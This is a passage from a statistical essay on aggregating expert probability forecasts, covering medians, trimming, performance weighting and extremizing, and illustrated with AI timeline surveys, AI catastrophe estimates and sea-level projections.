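An analyst can also take the median of the experts' probabilities for each year. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, this gives the same curve as taking the median of the years at each percentile. It also finds that the median probability is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

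Trimmed pools are a compromise between the mean and the median. In research summarised by the Darden School of Business, Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl distinguish two types. Exterior trimming drops the lowest and highest answers before averaging, which narrows the pooled curve and suits a panel whose average is underconfident. Interior trimming drops the moderate answers instead, which suits a panel that is overconfident because its members think alike.

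Suppose nine members of a ten-expert panel share the late expert's curve and one has the early expert's. The pooled chance of arrival before 2030 varies widely:

| Method | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|
| Interior trimming (drop the middle six answers) | 2.7% |
| Probability averaging | 1.1% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.03% |
| Median | 0.02% |
| Exterior trimming (drop the lowest and highest answers) | 0.02% |

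Exterior trimming removes the early expert, while interior trimming raises that expert's weight from a tenth to a quarter. To choose between them, the analyst has to know whether the panel is overconfident or underconfident. The analyst can judge this from past forecasts for a panel of economists, but not for a panel on AI catastrophe.

### How surveys have pooled AI timelines

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and received 170 responses. The forecasts are old, but they show how far the mean year can be from the median.

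| Probability that such machines exist | Median year | Mean year | Answers of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

The mean was later in every row because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before 2012. If one of the 163 people who could have given a date for the 50% question changed their answer from 2040 to 5000, the mean would rise by about 18 years. Changing it to 2012 instead would lower the mean by only about two months. Readers who see only the mean therefore can't tell that some respondents expect AI soon.

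An answer of "never" has no number to average, so Müller and Bostrom counted those answers separately and left them out. For the 90% question, this removed a sixth of the panel. A median can keep such answers by placing them after every date. Probability averaging can also keep them, because someone who thinks the probability will never reach 90% has a curve that levels off below 90%. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee offered no "never" option in their later survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They interpreted any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and discarded it, which affected 15 of the 164 completed responses.

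The 2016 survey of AI researchers used probability averaging. For a similar survey in 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. A gamma curve is defined by two numbers, its shape and scale, and the researchers drew the panel's curve from the median of each. They preferred this method because outliers affect it less and earlier research had found it more accurate. It gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, close to the result of probability averaging, but the curve was steeper, so it gave less probability to very early or very late dates.

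Taking the median of each curve parameter separately can also produce an opinion that nobody holds. The average waiting time under a gamma curve is its shape multiplied by its scale. Suppose three experts have shapes of 2, 5 and 6 and scales of 20, 8 and 30 years, so they expect average waits of 40, 40 and 180 years. The median shape is 5 and the median scale is 20 years, which give an average wait of 100 years.

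A gamma curve also assumes that AI will arrive eventually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may not believe this, and suspect that it explains part of the steepness. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey who gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years. The curve fitted to that respondent's answers gave 99.98%, so the remaining 10% had almost disappeared before any pooling. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through every answer, but this changed the pooled results very little.

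The choice between years and probabilities mattered much more. The table compares raw answers from the 2023 survey about AI that can do every task, and AI that can carry out every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance, every task | 20 | 1,310 |
| Years until a 50% chance, every occupation | 70 | 784,000 |
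| Chance within 10 years, every task | 10% | 18.3% |
| Chance within 10 years, every occupation | 0% | 6.0% |

The mean put AI absurdly far in the future when people answered in years, but made early arrival more likely than the median did when they answered in probabilities. For every occupation, the median probability within ten years was zero, even though some respondents gave a substantial one. Adamczewski found the same pattern across the survey. The median curve started below the mean curve and eventually overtook it, so the median gives less probability to both very early and very late arrival.

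He could not average the curves in log-odds because in nearly every year many of them were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. He chose the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether taken over years or over probabilities, but said he had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides more current dates, based on answers from April and May 2026. The question concerned an affordable AI system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of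 2047.

Asking separately whether and when an event will happen solves the problem of "never", but readers can easily miss that the dates assume it does happen. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens gives overall probabilities of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so an even chance comes in the late 2050s instead of 2050. These figures are rough, because they multiply one median by another.

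Very early arrival is also a tail, and it may matter more for safety because it would leave the least time to prepare. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts say superintelligent AI could come as early as 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The expert panel's 25th percentile of 2039 can't show how much probability its members give to such early dates.

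Recent experience is a reason not to trim early dates automatically. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it slightly. In the expert panel's own survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. Faster progress on software tasks makes experts who predict early dates harder to dismiss as outliers, though it doesn't prove that AI will soon match people at everything.

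### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The methods described so far weight all experts equally or drop answers based on their position relative to the other answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they quantify uncertainty. The organisers mix the questions of interest with test questions from the same field, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For every question, experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

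The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit an expert's stated percentiles. With 20 test questions, an ideal expert has one true answer below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the median, nine between the median and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert with two, eight, eight and two answers in those ranges scores about 0.62, while an overconfident expert with five in each scores about 0.00014.

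The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well on calibration by giving very wide ones. The organisers multiply the two scores, usually ignore experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, and weight the rest in proportion to the product. They then pool the curves by probability averaging with those weights. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so a well-calibrated expert with wide ranges usually gets more weight than a confident one who is often wrong.

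In the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues analysed, about three quarters of the 530 experts did badly enough on the test questions to fail a standard test of calibration. The differences between experts were too large to be luck. When the researchers shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times, the real panel's average calibration beat that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the studies, compared with the two or three expected if only luck separated the experts.

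Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether performance weights help on new questions. They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and scored the pooled curves on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42. Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. One found an advantage in only 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance, and another found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke argue that those tests were biased against performance weights because they removed one question at a time.

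The advantage of performance weights comes from their narrower curves. On new questions, equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weights. Narrower curves are useful to an engineer who needs a best estimate, but less so to someone who mainly wants to know how bad things could get. Performance weights can also remove dissent completely. In 12 of the 33 studies, the best-scoring combination was just the best expert's curve.

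Test questions can't check claims about rare events. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 16 independent events, and the true probability of each is 1%. There is an 85% chance that none of them happens, and the expert then looks calibrated even though their probabilities are ten times too low. Even if 0.1% is right, an organiser would need about 3,000 such questions to expect three events. The classical model avoids this problem by testing experts' 5th and 95th percentiles, but an expert who is reliable at 5% may not be reliable at 0.1%.

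The test questions must also resemble the questions of interest. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that this is difficult for phenomena that nobody has observed and whose causes are poorly understood. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI researchers four test questions, including whether self-driving cars of a certain level would be available by the end of 2019 and whether an OpenAI system would beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. These questions can test whether someone understands the pace of AI progress, but they are a much weaker test of that person's judgment about extinction, as the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament suggest.

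### When averages of best guesses don't settle down

Organisers sometimes ask experts for a single best guess instead of a full distribution. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues against averaging such guesses because experts' errors are fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are fairly common. An average stabilises as a panel grows if errors are thin-tailed, but it may never stabilise if they are fat-tailed, because a larger panel has more chances to include a guess that outweighs all the others. Cooke found that adding experts made averages of best guesses worse but improved calibration when the experts gave probabilities.

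An earlier paper, *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), reports that in the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Taking the median of their pooled distributions instead reduced this to 3.8 times with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. In one case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to the true number, 200.

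This way of measuring errors exaggerates the danger of high guesses. A guess 1,000 times too high has an error of 999, while one 1,000 times too low has an error of 0.999. Someone preparing for a catastrophe might consider the low guess worse. The conclusion still holds for averages of dates and damages, as the mean of 784,000 years in the 2023 AI survey shows. It doesn't apply to averages of probabilities, which stabilize as the panel grows because no answer can exceed 100%.

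### A published 95th percentile for sea-level rise

Climate scientists have already used the classical model to publish a tail estimate for planners. In 2018, 22 glaciologists attended workshops in the United States and Britain to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea levels. They gave percentiles for snow accumulation, ice discharge and surface run-off, and answered 16 test questions about glaciology (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024, *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*). *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports the pooled results for 2100.

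| Warming | Median contribution | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Once the researchers had added melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer water, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise with 5 °C of warming exceeded two metres, more than twice the upper figure in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 report. Bamber and colleagues concluded that planners should consider rises above two metres. In a University of Bristol press release, co-author Willy Aspinall warned that looking only at the "likely" range, as the 2013 report had done, could lead people to misjudge the true risks.

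The glaciologists also estimated how likely extremes are to occur together, such as the probability that Greenland's run-off exceeds its 95th percentile when its ice discharge exceeds its own. If the two were independent, this probability would be 5%. A common statistical model treats the most extreme values as independent even for processes that otherwise tend to rise together, so it can understate the chance of several extremes occurring at once. Including these dependencies raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

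The weights in this study were unstable, though. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for each of the 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 test questions. Only 8 of the 20 experts ever received any weight, and 7 of those received no weight in some recalculations and all of it in others. The 95th percentile could therefore depend heavily on which test questions the organisers chose. The organisers could have checked this by also publishing the result with equal weights.

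Planners do use the figure, but not always accurately. A slide from a University of Hawaii groundwater project cites the study as the source for a 10% chance that sea levels will rise by more than 6.5 feet (about two metres) by 2100. In the study, two metres is the 95th percentile under 5 °C of warming, so the chance of exceeding it in that scenario is 5%. The slide's 10% may come from the study's 90% range, which leaves 10% outside it, but half of that 10% is below the range.

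## Deciding whether to extremize

A pooled probability can be less confident than the panel's evidence justifies. To correct for this, some analysts extremize it, which means moving it away from a reference point, usually 50%. The standard method raises the pooled odds to a power a:

new odds = (pooled odds)^a

Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor a. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2, a pooled probability of 70% becomes 84%, and one of 30% becomes 16%. This correction has a good record on political forecasts. But it makes the small probability of a tail scenario even smaller, unless the analyst replaces the default reference point of 50% with one below the panel's estimate, in which case it raises the probability.

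### Why averages are often underconfident

Random error pulls the mean probability toward 50%, as Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so an expert near either end has more room to err toward 50% than away from it. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, and three experts answer 50%, 90% and 98.8%. The lowest and highest answers are equally far from 90% in log-odds, but the mean probability is 80%. Similarly, if the evidence supports 0.1% and the experts answer 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, the mean is 0.37%, so lowering it would correct an error. The median avoids this problem, and the mean log-odds arguably does too.

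All three rules produce underconfident estimates when experts hold different evidence. Each expert hedges because they know they are missing something, but the panel as a whole is missing less. In the earlier example, separate evidence moved each of the two experts from 50% to 25%. All three rules give 25%, although the combined evidence supports 10%. Squaring the odds corrects this by turning 1:3 into 1:9, or 10%. In general, n experts with entirely separate evidence need a = n, experts who have all seen the same evidence need a = 1, and real panels are somewhere in between.

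*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts isn't consistent with any set of information about the outcome, even if every individual forecast is. An analyst who averages therefore always leaves out some information, but this result doesn't tell them how far to extremize.

The case for extremizing is weaker in a Delphi study, because by the last round the experts have read one another's reasons and share much more of their evidence than they did at the start. An analyst who extremizes the final answers may count the same arguments twice.

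### The record on political questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested the method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their formula, which has one adjustable number, the power a, beat several widely used ways of pooling forecasts.

A larger test used data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study run from 2011 to 2015 with an American intelligence research agency. In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues analysed the project's forecasts of 462 events, with about 500 forecasters per event. The best power for the mean probability was about 3.4, and extremizing cut the average Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061. Powell and colleagues fitted the formula on nine tenths of the events and scored it on the rest, in rotation, so the gain doesn't come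 from scoring the formula on the events used to fit it. On 500 general knowledge statements, the best power was about 4.

Those gains are large, but extremizing also makes some errors larger. It improves the forecast when the mean is on the correct side of 50%, as it was for about 91% of the events, and worsens it otherwise. Powell and colleagues found that the more accurate methods tended to make the more extreme errors. An average Brier score weights every event equally, but someone preparing for a catastrophe cares most about the few occasions when the pooled forecast was confidently wrong.

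### What happens to a tail estimate

With the usual reference point of 50%, extremizing lowers every estimate that starts below it. Here is the ten-expert panel, in which nine say 0.1% and one says 50%:

| Rule | Before extremizing | After extremizing with a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Mean log-odds | 0.2% | 0.009% |
| Mean probability | 5.09% | 1.2% |

Extremizing the mean log-odds gives an estimate less than a tenth of the lowest answer anyone gave. That could be right if each of the nine respondents had found separate evidence against the catastrophe. But if all nine started from the fact that nothing like it has ever happened, the calculation counts the same argument many times.

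For the precaution that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100, the break-even probability is 1%. A government using the extremized mean of 1.2%, just above that threshold, would still buy it. If the analyst had set *a* to 1.73 instead of 1.5, the mean would have fallen to 0.6% and the government would have declined. With *a* set to 3.4, the value that fitted the political questions, the mean would be about 0.005%, leaving out a constant that the fit also adds.

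Survey formats often inflate tail estimates, which is a respectable argument for lowering them, but no single power undoes the inflation at every probability. In the earlier model of the pull toward an even split, a yes-or-no question turns a belief of 0.1% into an answer of 5.09% and a belief of 10% into 14%. Reversing the first distortion takes a power of about 2.4, and the second about 1.2.

### Extremizing away from a prior

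If experts start from a shared prior and then find separate evidence, the analyst should move the pooled figure away from that prior, wherever it is. In log-odds, the formula becomes:

new log-odds = prior + a × (pooled − prior)

This is the standard method when the prior is 50%, because the prior's log-odds are then zero. When the prior is 0.01%, the panel's mean log-odds, which correspond to a probability of 0.2%, are above the prior, so extremizing raises the estimate further, to 0.88%. The table uses a = 1.5 throughout.

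| Prior | Extremized median | Extremized mean log-odds | Extremized mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 0.009% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.28% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 0.32% | 0.88% | 55% |

With the same ten answers and the same power, extremizing can give anything from 0.003% to 55%, depending on the prior. The top figure is higher than the dissenter's estimate. The prior for an unprecedented AI catastrophe is disputed, and the choice between the mean and the mean log-odds also depends on it. Oddly, someone who thinks the catastrophe was very improbable to begin with should extremize the panel's estimate upward, because the experts must have seen evidence that raised it.

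The lecture slides *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* give a starker example, in which two forecasters put the probability of a volcanic eruption at 10% and 1%. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability is 0.1% with a prior of 50%, 1% with a prior of 10%, and 10% with a prior of 1%. With the slides' prior of one in 100 million, an eruption is almost certain, because each forecaster would need very strong evidence to move from that prior to 1% or more.

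The theory behind this method comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*. Their opening example is a forecast of economic growth. The historical average is 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, which average 1.3%. All three models know something beyond the historical average, so the analyst should move the pooled forecast further from 3%. How far depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which the analyst usually can't see. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore look for the power that does best in the worst case. For n experts it is:

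a = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

This gives a factor of 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) for large panels. For the three growth models the factor is 1.42, which lowers the forecast from 1.3% to 0.6%.

A method's score is the share it captures of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve. With seven experts, averaging guarantees about 25% of that improvement and extremizing about 31%. These guarantees require that each additional expert's evidence adds less than the one before, so they fail if the experts' evidence is useful only when combined. Suppose two experts each see a different coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Both experts say 50%, and no pooling rule can recover the answer from their forecasts, although between them they know it.

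Even when the guarantee holds, no fixed power suits every panel. The best amount of extremizing ranges from none, when the experts' evidence is identical, to a lot, when it is independent. Neyman makes the same point about medical tests. If test B tends to give a false positive whenever test A does, a patient who counts them separately will become too worried. In a comment on a later essay, he also suspected that analysts should extremize less when the experts' forecasts are close together, since that suggests shared information. This applies to the nine experts who all said 0.1%.

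The theorem also covers averages of the quantity itself, which for a yes-or-no event means averages of probabilities, not log-odds. The difference is large when probabilities are small. With a prior of 0.01%, moving the panel's 5.09% mean away from the prior by a factor of 1.5 in percentage points gives 7.6%. Making the same adjustment in log-odds gives the 55% in the table. With a prior of 50%, however, the percentage-point method gives an impossible probability of −17%.

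Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied the method to log-odds anyway and tested it on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus. These are the results when every forecast has equal weight:

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Extremized away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.393 |
| Extremized away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.377 |

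The 36% is the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Sevilla admits that using it is "in a sense cheating", because nobody knew it in advance, but he found that the rate had been fairly stable over time. On Metaculus, the better prior roughly doubled the gain in the logarithmic score and more than doubled it in the Brier score. After seeing a draft, Neyman thought it was unclear what the prior means for such questions, and argued that analysts should ultimately get the power from data rather than from his theorem.

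### Looking for an informed minority

Ordinary extremizing uses only the pooled figure, so it treats a panel with a lone dissenter like any other panel with the same average. Powell and colleagues designed the skew-adjusted extremized mean to do better. According to the University of York's *Forecasting and the wisdom of crowds*, it identifies small groups of especially well-informed forecasters. It looks for them in the skewness of the answers, a measure of how lopsided they are:

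log-odds of the forecast = constant + b × log-odds of the mean + c × cube root of the excess skewness

Here b plays the same role as the power a. The excess skewness is the skewness of the answers minus that of a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same mean and spread. This subtraction is needed because answers near 0% or 100% are lopsided even without a dissenting group. A positive excess means a minority gives higher probabilities than the rest. The analyst fits the constant, b and c on past questions, and the fitted values determine whether such minorities get more or less weight.

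Giving minorities more weight improved accuracy in both of Powell and colleagues' datasets. For the political events, the adjustment lowered the average Brier score from 0.061 to 0.046 and raised the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% from 91% to 95%. For the general knowledge statements, the score fell less, from 0.107 to 0.098. They suggest that often a few people hold a decisive fact that the others lack, like the person who looked up the genetic sequence in the earlier virus example.

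This method fails on the ten-expert panel, though it seems well suited to panels on AI catastrophe. The skewness of the ten answers is 2.67, while the matching beta distribution has a skewness of 3.80. The excess is −1.14, so with the positive c that Powell and colleagues found, the adjustment lowers the estimate. Even if the dissenter said 99%, the excess would only rise to about zero. When nearly everyone is close to 0%, the matching beta distribution already has a long upper tail, so one high answer doesn't stand out. Including skewness in the formula also raises the fitted b to 4.8, and that b alone would lower the panel's mean from 5.09% to about one in 1.3 million. Powell and colleagues never proposed the method for such panels, and an organiser shouldn't assume that it preserves a dissenter's influence there.

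### Whether a fitted power carries over

About 20% of the events in the Good Judgment Project happened. With rates like that, a few hundred questions are enough to show whether the pooled forecasts aren't extreme enough. But the best power can differ a lot even between two ordinary sets of questions. On Metaculus, Sevilla got the best results for the mean log-odds with a power of about 1.5, compared with 3.4 for the mean probability in the political data. On the 847 Metaculus questions in the earlier comparison of rules, a power of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic score of the mean log-odds from 0.409 to 0.430 and left the Brier score about the same.

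For events that almost never happen, the data can't determine the power a. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 resolved questions, each with a pooled probability of 0.1%, and that probability is correct. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If none does, every increase in a improves the score, so the fit selects the largest value allowed. If one event happens, the total squared error is 0.999 without extremizing and 1.000 with a = 1.5. That difference is too small to notice, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 30.

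### Pooling forecasts by language models

Language models are useful for testing these methods because they can answer thousands of questions for little money. Most of the tests use ForecastBench, a collection of questions from prediction markets and public datasets.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, extremized the forecasts of a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a fixed power of √3, a convention from an earlier system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Extremizing made the Brier score 1.7% worse, while averaging ten runs of the system improved it by 6.6%. The extremized forecasts came from one system answering each question once, so there was no separate evidence to combine. The result is therefore weak evidence against extremizing a varied panel's forecasts, but it does show that the theoretical power of √3 isn't a safe default.

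Extremizing also made the forecasts less consistent. When exactly one of a set of outcomes must happen, their probabilities should add up to 100%, but extremizing made violations of this rule grow by 28%. For example, three equally likely outcomes each have a probability of 33%. Extremizing with √3 lowers each to 23%, so the total falls to 69%. A survey that splits catastrophe into causes would have the same problem if the analyst extremized each cause separately.

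Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined five runs of the same model and fitted a multiplier for their average log-odds. The fitted value was 1, which means no adjustment. But the method could only shrink forecasts toward 50%, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from extremizing. A separate test of recalibration, which could either shrink or extremize forecasts, found no clear overall gain for the main model. Murphy's system also replaces any submitted probability below 2% with 2%. This prevents disastrous scores on ordinary questions, but it means the system can't distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

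Forecasts from different models add more than repeated runs of one model, but less than the number of models suggests. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied 70 model forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so some of these pairs may have succeeded partly by luck. The researchers fit a weight for each model and didn't require the weights to add up to one, so the data determine how far to extremize as well as how much weight each model gets. Adding more models didn't consistently help. They also cite research showing that the best models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that weaker but more varied models can contribute more.

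Learned weights have another weakness when the forecasters are language models. Douven (2026) pooled fifteen models in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* and warned that they may have seen the answers to past questions in training. Weights fitted on those questions may then favor models that remember the answers, which doesn't help with events that haven't happened yet.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has published language models' forecasts of catastrophe on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). At launch it used four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The pooled forecast is the unweighted median,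 without extremizing.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the results from 10 September. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Horizon | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

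The Institute's human experts had given an AI catastrophe a 2% probability for 2050, a third of the models' median of 6%. The four models' forecasts for that year ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median is 6%, the middle two forecasts must add up to 12%, which makes the mean of all four 5.25%. The mean is lower than the median because Opus 5's forecast is well below the other three.

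Extremizing would change the result much more than the choice between those two rules. With a = 1.5, it would lower the 6% to 1.6% if the prior is 50%, and raise it to 14% if the prior is 1%. The Institute's decision not to extremize the median is sensible, because the four models' agreement is weak evidence of separate knowledge. They come from two companies, probably learned from much of the same text, and can find the same expert surveys online.

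One reason the Institute gives for trusting such forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. That is impressive, but ForecastBench uses questions that resolve, and accuracy on those is weak evidence for the accuracy of a 6% forecast of an unprecedented disaster. The dashboard is more useful for tracking how forecasts change over time or comparing them under different conditions. For example, when each model assumed that AI capabilities would reach the 75th percentile of its own six-month forecast, the pooled estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

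### When extremizing is reasonable

An analyst needs resolved questions of the same kind before choosing a power. Such questions exist for AI benchmark scores and common security incidents, and a power fitted on some of them and tested on others may well improve the pooled forecast. There are none for extinction, and an analyst who borrows a power from forecasts of elections or wars assumes that experts are just as timid about extinction as they are about those events.

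Extremizing also requires the experts' evidence to be at least partly independent. Organisers can check this by asking experts what evidence they used. If 30 experts cite the same three papers, a power close to 1 is appropriate however many of them agree. First-round answers suit extremizing better than answers given after a discussion.

Finally, the analyst has to state a prior before seeing the results, even if that prior is 50%. A commenter on Sevilla's essay suggested measuring the prior by asking well-calibrated forecasters who know little about the subject to answer without much research. The 2022 tournament roughly illustrates this, although its superforecasters had months to study the question. They gave extinction from AI a median of 0.38%, and the AI experts gave 3%. With a = 1.5, extremizing the experts' figure away from the superforecasters' gives 8%, while extremizing it away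 from 50% gives 0.5%. An analyst who can't defend either prior should publish the experts' 3% without extremizing it.

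## Reporting results so that readers can see the tail

The ten-expert panel's answers can yield 0.1%, 0.2% or 5.09%, and much higher or lower figures after extremizing. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't work out the others. To judge a tail scenario, readers need to know how many experts gave high estimates, how high those estimates were and exactly what question the experts answered.

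### A table for the ten-expert panel

Publishing the mean alongside the median is a good start, but very different panels can share both. Suppose a second panel has six experts who say 0.1% and four who say 12.6%. Like the panel with nine answers of 0.1% and one of 50%, it has a median of 0.1% and a mean of 5.1%. A fuller report would show how the two differ:

| What to publish | Nine say 0.1%, one says 50% | Six say 0.1%, four say 12.6% |
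|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 10 | 10 |
| Answers from 0.1% to under 1% | 9 | 6 |
| Answers from 1% to under 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Answers of 10% or more | 1 | 4 |
| Lower quartile | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Median forecast | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Upper quartile | 0.1% | 12.6% |
| 90th percentile | 0.1% to 45%, depending on the formula | 12.6% |
| Highest answer | 50% | 12.6% |
| Mean probability | 5.1% | 5.1% |
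| Mean log-odds | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Share of experts above 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Share of experts above 10% | 10% | 40% |

The single answer of 50% could be a mistake, or a way of saying "no idea". Four people are unlikely to have made the same mistake, so the second panel is better evidence of real concern, even though nobody on it gave an answer above 12.6%.

Percentiles near the top are unreliable in a small panel. The 90th percentile of ten answers lies between the ninth and tenth, and four common formulas put it at 0.1%, 5.09%, 25.05% and 45.01% for the first panel. An organiser with fewer than about 30 answers should print them all. With several hundred answers, the formulas usually agree, and the 90th percentile becomes one of the most useful numbers in the report.

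The counts in the table form a crude histogram with a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase has the same width. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so answers of exactly zero need a separate bar.

For charts of AI timelines, Adamczewski recommends a shaded band that covers the middle half of the experts' curves. This shows the range of ordinary opinion more clearly than the random selection of individual curves in earlier charts of the AI Impacts survey. But the band leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the panel, so for the first panel in the table, both its edges would be at 0.1%.

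Readers also need to know how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose the survey defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, and also asked about two worse outcomes. The exceedance probabilities might be:

| Outcome | Each of the nine | Dissenter | Median forecast | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million deaths | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 5.09% |
| At least 100 million deaths | 0.01% | 20% | 0.01% | 2.01% |
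| Extinction | 0.001% | 5% | 0.001% | 0.50% |

From the first row to the last, the median falls a hundredfold but the mean falls only tenfold, because the dissenter's estimates fall more slowly than everyone else's. A reader who saw only the first row might assume that the dissenter's estimate for extinction is 500 times as high as the others', when it is 5,000 times as high.

Finally, the report should give each question's exact wording and deadline, the dates of the survey and the response rate, and the organisers should release the individual answers, as Saeri and colleagues did. Each expert's answers should stay together in one row, so that readers can multiply one person's figures for several steps before averaging across experts. On a small panel, colleagues may be able to guess who said 50%, so the organisers should remove job titles and employers, and tell the experts beforehand what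 they will publish.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide spread on a chart can mean that each expert is unsure, or that the experts are sure of different things. Suppose all ten members of a panel give a 10% chance that AI will cause a $1 trillion loss and a 90% chance that it will cause none. On another panel, one member is certain of the loss and the other nine are certain there won't be one. Averaging the probabilities gives the same pooled distribution for both panels. A government advised by the first panel might pay for research or wait for more evidence. With the second, it should first ask the lone member to explain, because either that member or the other nine are certain of something false.

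The law of total variance separates the two sources of spread:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

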